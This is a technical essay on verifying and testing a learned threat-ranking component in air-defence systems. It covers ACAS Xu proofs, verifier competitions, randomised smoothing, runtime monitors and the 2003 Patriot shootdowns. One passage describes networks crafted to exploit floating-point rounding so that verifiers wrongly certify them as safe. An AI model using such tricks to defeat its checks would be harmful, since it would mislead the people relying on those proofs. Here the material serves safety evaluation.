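*h*₁ = max(0, *c* + *s*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *c* − 0.6)

score = 0.5*h*₁ − 0.2*h*₂

The function max(0, ·), or ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The second neuron makes closeness count for less once closeness passes 0.6. Track A has *c* = 0.80 and *s* = 0.70, which gives 0.71. Track B has *c* = 0.70 and *s* = 0.72, which gives 0.69.

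With ε = 0.01, the ranges are:

| | Track A | Track B |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| *s* | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| *h*₁ | 1.48 to 1.52 | 1.40 to 1.44 |
| *h*₂ | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| Score | 0.698 to 0.722 | 0.678 to 0.702 |

A's lowest score, which combines the smallest *h*₁ with the largest *h*₂, is 0.5 × 1.48 − 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.698. B's highest score is 0.702. The ranges overlap, so the verifier returns "unknown".

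In fact, A always stays ahead of B. The figure of 0.698 uses a closeness of 0.79 in the first neuron and 0.81 in the second, but an aircraft has only one closeness at a time. Both neurons are positive throughout these ranges, so the score simplifies to 0.3*c* + 0.5*s* + 0.12. With that formula, A scores at least 0.702 and B at most 0.698.

The verifier can tighten the bounds in two common ways. It can carry formulas like this one through the network instead of numbers, or it can split the region and bound each piece. Cutting the closeness range in half raises A's lowest score to 0.700 and lowers B's highest to 0.700, which is not quite enough. Cutting it into quarters gives 0.701 and 0.699, which completes the proof. But splitting each of 26 inputs into quarters would make 4.5 × 10^15 pieces, so a verifier has to choose its splits carefully.

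With ε = 0.005, plain intervals are enough to prove the property, because A scores at least 0.704 and B at most 0.696. With ε = 0.02, plain intervals again give "unknown", but this time the property is false, because A scores 0.694 at *c* = 0.78 and *s* = 0.68, while B scores 0.706 at *c* = 0.72 and *s* = 0.74. A tester shouldn't count "unknown" as a weak pass, since the property may be true or false.

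The Lipschitz bound is a cruder proof of the same kind, since it applies one steepest slope everywhere.

### ACAS Xu: a table too big for the aircraft

The best-known proofs about a neural network concern ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells an aircraft whether to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers first computed the best advice for a huge number of encounters and stored the results in a lookup table.

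A lookup table is deterministic, and an engineer can in principle check every entry. But the aircraft collision avoidance table needed over two gigabytes of memory, too much for existing avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training neural networks to approximate the table. In simulation, the networks performed as well as the original. Splitting the table into parts and training a small network for each made them as fast as a table lookup. The 45 networks together take up less than three megabytes.

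*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes shrinking the table by storing it as a diagram of yes-or-no decisions instead of a network.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties of the 45 networks. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which network to use.

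The network gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one is 3. The advisory with the lowest score ranks first. Apart from the reversed scale, this is the same operation as ranking threats, so a property such as "clear of conflict never comes first in this region" is a statement about a ranking.

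Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that such simulations can't rule out faults in a network, because it also produces outputs for all the inputs between those tested.

### How Reluplex searches

If every neuron's state, on or off, is known, the network reduces to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can determine whether any input breaks the property. But 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations of states, about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

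Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, treats each neuron's input and output as separate unknowns that may be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times.

The Reluplex paper gives a small example of a network with one input and two hidden neurons, whose output equals its input for values from 0 to 1. Reluplex checks whether any input in that range gives an output of at least 0.5. It sets the output to 0.5 and works backwards. One hidden neuron must output 0.5, so the inputs to that neuron and to the network must also be 0.5. Reluplex finds this solution without splitting the problem into separate cases.

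On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex also repeatedly narrowed the range of values each neuron could take. After it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, this narrowing often made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one. These are the ones they describe most fully:

| Property | Result | Total time |
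|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a set limit | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear" never ranks last | Proved on 1 network, refuted on 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: "clear" never ranks first (two properties) | Both proved on 42 networks | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" ranks first | Proved on 1 network | 5 hours |
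| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": advice is "clear" or "weak left" | Refuted on 1 network | 11 hours |

Three other properties of single networks held, and the slowest took 50 hours to prove. The listed times for all ten properties add up to about ten days of computing.

The two refutations had different causes. The advice after "weak left" was a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. In the other case, the property was wrong. Katz and colleagues report that the networks' behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear" may rank last if the previous advice was a turn.

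They also tested the kind of property a threat-ranking tester would start with. They took five input points for one network and asked whether the first-ranked advisory stayed first when every input value changed by up to δ (the ε above). At one point, it stayed first for δ = 0.025 but not for 0.05. At another, it stayed first even for 0.1. Proofs took longer for larger regions. At the sec­ond of these points, the proof took six seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

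A stronger property would cover all inputs at once. Proving it requires comparing two copies of the network whose inputs differ slightly, which Katz and colleagues could do only for small networks. Proving a ranking of A and B when one radar error affects both also requires two linked copies of the scorer, so it shares some of that difficulty.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This is partly good news, because anyone can quickly check a claimed counterexample to a property by running the network once.

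Verification is also at least as hard as a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a set of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each with three terms, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The task is to choose values for the variables that make at least one term true in every clause.

A network can encode the puzzle. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and replace "not *c*" with 1 − *c*. For a clause with terms *p*, *q* and *r*, one ReLU neuron is enough to compute

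1 − max(0, 1 − (*p* + *q* + *r*)).

If all three terms are 0, the result is 0. If one or more are 1, the result is exactly 1. The network then adds up the results for all *n* clauses, and the total reaches *n* only if every clause is true. Asking whether any input makes the output equal *n* is therefore the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra neurons force each input to stay close to 0 or 1.)

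A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Nobody has found a method that can, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This concerns the worst case, though, and trained networks rarely encode such puzzles. Verifiers have also improved enormously since 2017.

### What verifiers can manage now

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 tools on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. The ACAS Xu set now has 186 problems, including the ones on which Reluplex ran out of time. Three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and refuting 47.

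Some of the other results, counting a problem as settled if the best tool proved or refuted the property, were:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | about 6 minutes on average | 62 of 62 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | about 17 minutes on average | 20 of 21 |
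| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since the image generators include much larger networks than the classifiers but have only five inputs to vary. The 80 per cent for the classifiers is probably lower than the tools would achieve on typical images, because the people who set the problems removed any that a basic method could already prove.

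Developers can also train a network to make proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One set of problems used image classifiers trained in this way. A network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in each pixel value classified 84 per cent of images correctly. The same design trained for changes of 8/255 classified 57 per cent correctly, and a verifier could guarantee only 35 per cent. Even with such training, the best tool settled only 38 of the 60 problems, although the organisers had chosen many of them for their difficulty.

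A scorer like Taşdemir and Atan's is tiny by these standards. If its ten hidden units were ReLUs, there would be only 1,024 on-off combinations for one track and about a million for two, so a verifier could try them all. A scorer that uses attention to compare all the tracks in a scene would be much harder to verify, which is another practical reason to score each track alone. The competition's vision transformers, which also use attention, have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to suit the verifiers.

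Verifiers have bugs, like other software. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from the competition's fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. They list none for the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using an AI coding assistant. A tester can reduce the risk of a wrong result by running two tools that don't share code, and by trying them first on problems with known answers. The competition includes a set of 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles for this purpose.

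A tool can also report that a property holds without having proved it. The entry called SobolBox samples many inputs and declares a property true if it finds no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. It gave 157 correct answers and no wrong ones on ACAS Xu, but gave two wrong answers on the image generators.

### A statistical guarantee for larger networks

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee, but it works on a network of any size because it needs only the network's outputs. The component makes many copies of the scene, adds random noise to each, scores A and B in every copy, and ranks A above B if A scores higher in most of them.

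Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every input, and A wins with probability *p*. If the true scene then shifts by a total distance *d*, the old and new clouds of noisy copies still overlap, so A's chance of winning can't fall very far. Whatever the network, it stays at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function from the swap formula and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This remains above one half as long as *d* < σΦ⁻¹(*p*), and within that distance A keeps its majority.

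For example, a tester might measure each input in units of its sensor's standard error and set σ to 1. If A wins in 760 of 1,000 copies, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is at least 0.738, which gives a safe distance of 0.64. If *p* were 0.99, the distance would be 2.3.

The distance combines the shifts in all the inputs of both tracks. With 26 inputs for each track, a distance of 0.64 allows every input to move by only about 0.09 standard errors at once. The guarantee applies to the majority vote and does not cover the original scorer's single answer. Each ranking takes about 1,000 times as much computing, and there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong because the random copies were unrepresentative. Majorities over pairs can also form a cycle, as with the three experts who ranked ABC, BCA and CAB, though this should be rare.

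NNV and n2v, two of the competition tools, offer a different statistical method for networks that are too large to prove properties about. They can use conformal prediction to estimate the range of outputs from samples, but this guarantee is also only probabilistic.

Most of this work concerns classifiers and controllers. None of the problems Ladner and colleagues describe involves ranking a list of objects, though the five ACAS Xu advisories come close. RobustMask, the defence for text-search models, certifies the robustness of rankings against an attacker's changes to the words in a document, but these are very different from errors in a radar reading. A tester who wants a certificate for a threat ranking will probably have to set it up pair by pair, as above.

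### The proved network and the running one

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. But the component in the combat system uses floating-point numbers, whose sum can depend on the order of addition. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a correct bound on the exact output may not hold for the output of the running network.

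Their example is a sum of three numbers in 64-bit arithmetic:

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1.

In double precision, a computer that calculates (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gets 0, because it can't store 2^53 + 1 and rounds it to 2^53. Calculating (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 instead gives the exact answer, 1. A verifier that adds in the second order can therefore correctly report that the exact sum is never below 1, while a machine that adds in the first order outputs 0.

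Szász and colleagues built networks to exploit such differences, and all eight verifiers they tested, including well-known ones, wrongly reported some of these networks as safe. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found inputs that violated a complete verifier's guarantees and built networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. This matters most to a buyer who accepts a supplier's network because it comes with a proof, because in an honestly trained scorer, rounding usually changes only the last digits of a score.

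Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their checks on the accumulated error don't guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard note that other researchers have since seen Reluplex occasionally give wrong results.

The competition's organisers now run every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. A tester can simply run each counterexample on the actual component.

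For the proofs themselves, there are three remedies.

The first option is to fix the order of operations. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds cover the network as it runs if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the machine. A scorer that always uses one fixed routine, as recommended for repeatability, is therefore also easier to verify. If the order can vary, finding the order that gives the lowest total is probably a very hard problem.

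Another option is to allow for the worst possible rounding. Jia and Rinard say a verifier must model the arithmetic either exactly or conservatively. A standard bound on the error from adding *n* numbers in any order is about (*n* − 1) × *u* × (the sum of their sizes), where *u* is the largest relative error in one rounding. For the three-number example, *u* is 2^-53 and the bound is 4, well above the difference between 0 and 1. For 26 ordinary terms in 32-bit arithmetic whose sizes add up to 10, the bound is about 0.000015. If such a calculation for the whole network shows that rounding can't move any score by more than 0.0001, the tester should have the verifier prove that A leads B by more than 0.0002, instead of by more than zero.

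The third is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of one small step. The order of addition then doesn't affect the result, as with whole numbers, and each multiplication has a known maximum rounding error. With a step of 1/65,536, rounding 26 products to the nearest step changes their sum by at most 0.0002. Szász and colleagues mention this as a promising way to get proofs that hold for the running network, and Jia and Rinard also suggest networks that avoid floating point. The verifier then has to work on the converted network.

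### Choosing what to prove

A verifier checks whether a system has a given property, not whether that property is the right one to require. For example, the 35 ACAS Xu networks that failed a property turned out to be acceptable. The opposite mistake, passing an unacceptable system, is more dangerous because nothing draws attention to it. A scorer that ranked aircraft by altitude alone would pass any check that heading errors can't reorder its list.

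A proof that A stays above B doesn't show that A should rank above B, because there is often no agreed reference ranking. But officers may agree on simpler rules, such as that an aircraft's score must never fall when it comes closer and nothing else changes. The aircraft-parts problems in the competition include properties of this type, known as monotonicity, and seven tools settled all 62 problems in that set. The rule may need exceptions, since a missile that has passed below its minimum launch distance may become less dangerous as it gets closer.

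A proof also doesn't cover inputs outside its region. With 26 inputs scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, the region around one recorded track covers about 7 × 10^-45 of the possible inputs. Although that region contains infinitely many points, a million such proofs would still cover almost none of the input space. Properties like those of ACAS Xu, which apply whenever the intruder is directly ahead, cover far more of it and are worth trying first on a small scorer.

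The region has to include the errors that occur in use. A lost identification reply or a change of type moves an input by much more than 0.01, so the tester needs a separate proof for each such case. The limit ε also applies to the scorer's input after track filtering. If the filter is still settling after a restart, or a clock error has put a track hundreds of metres out of place, the scorer may be working outside the proved region without any sign of it.

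## Decide what to accept and limit the harm of a wrong order

An evaluator can use tests and proofs to find out how often the list changes, how often the component fails in each kind of scene, and how far the inputs can move before a proof stops applying. To decide whether the component should enter service, the evaluator must also work out which wrong orders would cause harm, how many of them are tolerable, and what could stop a wrong order from reaching a weapon.

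### Count the swaps that change an engagement

The tester can run every ranking from the noise test through the weapon-assignment software and record which aircraft the system would engage. Suppose the order changes in 620 of 1,000 noisy runs of the ten-track scene, but the set of engaged aircraft changes in only 240. In 236 of these, the software assigns the launcher to B instead of A, and officers can't agree which of the two is more dangerous. In the other four, the system fails to engage an approaching bomber.

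The relevant figure is 0.4 per cent, not the swap rate, which makes the component look much worse. Only four cases count towards that figure, so the true rate for this scene could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1 per cent. If the requirement were 0.1 per cent, the evaluator could not say that the component had met it.

The harm from a wrong order also depends on when it occurs. A two-second error has no effect while no weapon is ready, but if the operator commits the only launcher while the list is wrong, correcting it a second later won't recover the missile.

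### Set a tolerable rate

A low rate of harmful orders per look can still mean a high rate per raid. If a harmful order appears on 0.2 per cent of looks, independently, a five-minute raid with one look a second has a 45 per cent chance of at least one. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives a similar example from factory inspection. A model that classifies 95 per cent of image patches correctly will make at least one mistake on 78.5 per cent of items that need 30 patches. The requirement should therefore limit the chance of a harmful order per raid or per friendly flight.

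Friendly flights usually far outnumber attacks. In a 2005 report on the Patriot, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 2003 Iraq war and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. Suppose a commander will accept a 1 per cent chance of shooting down one friendly aircraft in such a campaign. The tolerable rate is then one in 4.1 million flights, and by the 3/*p* rule it would take about 12 million failure-free tests to show that the system meets it. If an operator reliably stopped nine out of ten wrong engagements, 1.2 million tests would be enough. Because the lower figure depends on the operator, the operator's reliability also needs evidence.

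The evaluator should run the existing fixed-rule scorer through the same scenes. A learned scorer that fails in 0.4 per cent of raids may still be the better choice if the fixed-rule scorer fails in 2 per cent. The average failure rate isn't enough for this comparison, because the learned scorer might do better against single aircraft and worse in massed raids.

Acceptance can also be conditional, and the conditions should match what the tester tried. If a component was tested with up to 20 tracks, for 24 hours after start-up and with learning off, its approval should state those limits. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders in September 2026 to weigh the risk of delaying counter-drone systems alongside the risk of using them. Officials are to give interim or conditional approvals when tests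 indicate a low or manageable risk. That is reasonable when drones are already attacking, provided somebody checks that users keep to the conditions.

### What the US guidebook tells testers

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) advises government teams that test AI during development. The department writes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small input changes can alter their outputs. This is the guidebook's first release, and the department plans to cover generative AI and reinforcement learning more fully in later ones.

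The guidebook describes a "practical irreproducibility" in components whose output can change sharply with a tiny difference in input. Even if such a component is deterministic, a second test flight may give a different result if the team can't recreate the sensor readings exactly.

The department also warns against filling the gaps between tests by interpolation. This is usually safe for a physical system, whose behaviour tends to change smoothly, but a learned scorer that gives an aircraft 0.5 at 200 metres per second and 0.6 at 300 could give it 0.8 at 247, where interpolation would predict about 0.55. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and using automated searches and red teams (testers who play the enemy) to find the worst cases. It recommends formal methods as a supplement, with the reservations about network size and rounding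 that apply to any proof.

One of its examples is a chemical-attack detector. If the contract rewards the developer only for detecting attacks, training will tend to increase false alarms, possibly enough to make the detector unusable. A threat scorer could go wrong in the same way if its developer were paid only for putting bombers at the top. The department writes that developers generally can't determine how much error a mission can tolerate, so somebody has to tell them before training.

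The guidebook does not focus on systems whose only AI is hand-written rules, which it calls "just software". That is fair as far as test methods go, but such rules can still be unsafe, and some of the worst ranking and classification failures on record in air defence came from fixed rules.

### Directive 3000.09 and the test offices

The guidebook is advice, whereas the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is policy. It covers semi-autonomous as well as autonomous functions, and its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that prioritise targets for an operator. A threat-ranking component can therefore fall under it even if a person approves every shot. The directive also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

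The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The memorandum also requires a yearly review, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. A test report should therefore name the version of the directive it used.

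The offices that do the testing are also changing. National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) quotes the directive as requiring the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to judge whether weapons under the office's oversight have met test standards in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. For autonomous systems, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists three kinds of organisation to watch: a portfolio office for unmanned systems that would handle development testing, a joint task force that would handle operational testing, and the services' own acquisition organisations, which would do most of the buying.

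The portfolio office's leaders wrote in October 2026 that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Exercises are good for finding common problems, but 100 raids without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent.

Somebody also needs to monitor the conditions of use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and those from three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this.

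### A civil aviation approach

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards an approval procedure. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, sets objectives for a company that wants to put a learned component in an aircraft or an air-traffic system. Level 1 components assist a person, and Level 2 components work with a person in a team. The amount of evidence required depends on the level and on how serious a failure would be.

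The company first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the component is supposed to work. It then has to show that the training and test data cover that domain, and that the trained model is stable when its inputs vary slightly and works in adverse conditions. The parameters stay fixed after approval, so an adaptive component doesn't qualify.

Most of this would suit a threat scorer. The American guidebook calls for much of the same evidence, but EASA bases a decision on it, so a company that hasn't defined its domain can't claim to have covered it. The method is weaker for combat systems because an enemy will try to push them outside the approved conditions, while an airline can usually keep its aircraft inside them. An evaluator who uses the method needs to say what happens when the component leaves its domain.

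### Show close tracks as tied

The simplest safeguard is to stop displaying an order that the data don't support. If noise in each score has σ = 0.02, the scores of two equally dangerous tracks would differ by more than 0.055 on only 5 per cent of looks. The display could treat any smaller gap as a tie.

Ties don't always form neat groups, though. Suppose four tracks score 0.71, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.50. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A is clearly ahead of C. A rank interval avoids the contradiction by giving the highest and lowest place each track could hold:

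| Track | Score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 1–2 |
| B | 0.69 | 1–3 |
| C | 0.64 | 2–3 |
| D | 0.50 | 4 |

The software finds a track's highest possible place by counting the tracks clearly above it and adding one. It finds the lowest possible place by subtracting the number of tracks clearly below it from the total number of tracks.

The operator can now see that choosing A over B is a matter of judgement, but still has to choose. With one launcher and little time, the operator may prefer a plain list to ranks of "1–2" and "1–3". Weapon-assignment software also needs a definite order, so the system still needs its tie-breaking rule. The intervals cover only sensor noise, so if the scorer consistently underrates a type of bomber, it will rank that bomber too low and give it a narrow, falsely reassuring interval.

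An opinion piece on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that operators should also see the basis for each ranking and be able to override it. The piece is about equipment alerts, but its advice also applies to threat rankings. An officer who sees that A ranks first because of a missing identification reply can try to contact the aircraft.

### Make a lead persist

Another option is to keep the current order until the lower-ranked threat has led clearly for several looks. In the margin example, A's true score is 0.02 above B's, and each score has independent noise with σ = 0.02. If B moves up only after leading by at least 0.03 on three successive looks, noise has to shift the margin by at least 0.05 each time. The probability of this is Φ(−1.77), or 3.9 per cent, on one look and 0.039³, or about 0.006 per cent, on all three.

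| Condition for putting B first | Chance that noise meets it |
|---|---|
| B leads on one look | 24% |
| B leads on three successive looks | 1.4% |
| B leads by 0.03 on one look | 3.9% |
| B leads by 0.03 on three successive looks | 0.006% |

The last figure is the chance of a false swap in one particular set of three looks. A five-minute raid with a look every second has nearly 300 such sets, so the chance of at least one false swap during the raid is about 1.6 per cent.

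The calculation also assumes that the noise on each look is independent, which would be false with a track filter or a misaligned radar. If an error lasted for all three looks, the chance of a false swap would be 3.9 per cent, nearly 700 times higher. The tester should therefore measure the false-swap rate on complete recordings instead of relying on the formula.

The rule also delays real changes. If B becomes more dangerous just after a look, the third confirming look comes three seconds later, and at 300 metres per second B has covered 900 metres. The wait is usually longer, because noise also interrupts real leads. If B's true lead is 0.04, the rule takes about eight looks on average to confirm it, and B covers 2.4 kilometres. If the lead is only 0.02, confirmation takes about half a minute, and B covers more than 9 kilometres.

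A designer can reduce the delay by letting a very large lead take effect at once. The same noise would make B appear to lead by 0.15 on about one look in a billion. But a wrong aircraft type or a lost reply might produce a jump that large, and the system would then display the mistake immediately.

Persistence works equally well with written and learned scorers. It adds hidden state, because the order on the screen depends on earlier looks. The log therefore has to include the displayed order and the number of looks for which each challenger has led.

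### Hand control to a simpler rule

Tie displays and persistence rules deal with noise. For larger errors, the designer can add a runtime monitor, which checks the learned component during operation and can override it. The Department of Defense calls this runtime assurance. A decision module checks each input and output and uses the learned model's answer only if the model seems dependable in that situation. Otherwise it uses a simpler alternative that performs less well on average but is easier to trust.

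In a threat-ranking system, the alternative might sort tracks by time to reach the asset, a rule short enough for engineers to check by hand. The decision module could switch to it when an input is outside the range seen in training, when a score is unusually high or low, or when a slight change in the input would reorder the top three tracks.

Knowing when to switch is much harder. As the National Academies committee explains, AI models can't reliably detect data unlike their training data. Checking whether each input is within its training range catches only some cases. For example, a speed of 300 metres per second and an altitude of 50 metres may each be common in the training data, even though no aircraft in it had both.

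Unnecessary hand-overs also do harm. Suppose the learned scorer misranks 1 per cent of scenes and the simple rule misranks 5 per cent. The monitor catches 80 per cent of the learned scorer's mistakes, but it also hands over to the rule in 10 per cent of the scenes that the scorer got right. The scenes with caught mistakes are probably difficult, so suppose the rule also misranks 30 per cent of them.

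| Source of error | Share of all scenes |
|---|---|
| Mistakes the monitor misses | 0.20% |
| Caught mistakes that the rule also gets wrong | 0.24% |
| Correct rankings that the rule replaces with wrong ones | 0.50% |
| Total | 0.94% |

The monitor has barely improved on the original 1 per cent. If it handed over in only 2 per cent of the good scenes, the total would fall to 0.54 per cent.

The hand-over can also cause swaps. Suppose the scorer puts A first, the rule puts B first, and the monitor switches between them at a speed limit of 600 metres per second. If an aircraft's measured speed varies between 598 and 602, the list will alternate between the two orders, although each method's ranking is steady. The designer can require ten normal looks before control returns to the scorer, but the system then uses the weaker rule for longer. The rule may also share the scorer's faults. If both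 use the same track filter and clock, an error like the one at Dhahran could make both wrong at once.

If the alternative is a person, that person has to know that control has changed. The Cove article describes the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker near Singapore. Steering control had moved from one bridge station to another without the helmsman realising it. The ship's displays showed which station had control, but nobody registered the change. The crew responded to a steering failure that didn't exist while the ship turned into the path of other ships, and ten sailors died in the collision.

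To test a monitor, the tester has to make the learned component fail on purpose. For hidden attacks on a model, the National Academies committee recommends simulating the attack and checking that the monitor detects it. For a ranking component, the tester could load damaged parameters, corrupt an aircraft's type or freeze one sensor. The tester then measures how long the switch takes, how well the rule ranks the scenes it receives, and whether control returns cleanly.

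### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Two shootings in the 2003 Iraq war, both involving fixed rules, are a test of the common view that none of this matters much if an officer approves every engagement.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met those rules as it descended towards the airfield. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

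The crew checked for an identification reply and got none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about one minute to decide. They were trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little training in recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

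The crew checking the system followed their rules of engagement, but almost everything they knew about the aircraft came from that same system. A persistence rule might have saved the Tornado, but the same wait could have killed the system's crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

Less than two weeks later, on 2 April, another Patriot engagement destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

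The Defense Science Board examined the Patriot's performance after the war and found that the identification equipment had performed poorly, that batteries lacked a shared picture of the air, and that the system ran largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. It called for more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. The board seems right that the human check still had to be designed, because adding an approval button would not have given the crew more time or a second source of information.

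### How operators treat a machine's advice

Experiments have found the same tendency to trust a machine, and also a tendency to distrust it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. These students responded to only 59 per cent of the events the aid failed to mention, while students without an aid responded to 97 per cent. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong advice when accurate gauges contradicted it.

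Visible mistakes can have the reverse effect. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked people to find a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, people distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why it might make mistakes restored their trust, even when the detector didn't deserve it.

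A threat list that keeps changing could plausibly do the same, leading operators to ignore it when it is right. But neither experiment tested a list with an unstable order, and results from students in a laboratory may not apply to trained air-defence crews.

Experience with AI also affects how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced. A short introductory course could therefore make over-reliance worse.

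Stadelmann and colleagues draw on philosophical work which holds that "meaningful human control" requires more than a person's presence or power of veto. They argue that operators should understand how learned systems fail and train with the particular system they will use. They don't measure how much such training would help, but the Tornado inquiry supports the need for it.

The human role may also shrink. American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Distraction is more dangerous when an operator has to stop an action than when they have to start it, because doing nothing lets the engagement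 go ahead.

An evaluator can measure the human check like any other part of the system. During exercises, the tester inserts wrong rankings without warning, at the pace of a real raid, and counts how many the crews catch. The tester also includes correct rankings, because otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. If crews catch 45 of 50 wrong rankings, the true rate could be from 78 to 97 per cent. A cautious evaluator would assume 78 per cent, at which the check reduces the number of wrong engagements by a factor of about 4.5, less than half the factor of ten assumed earlier.
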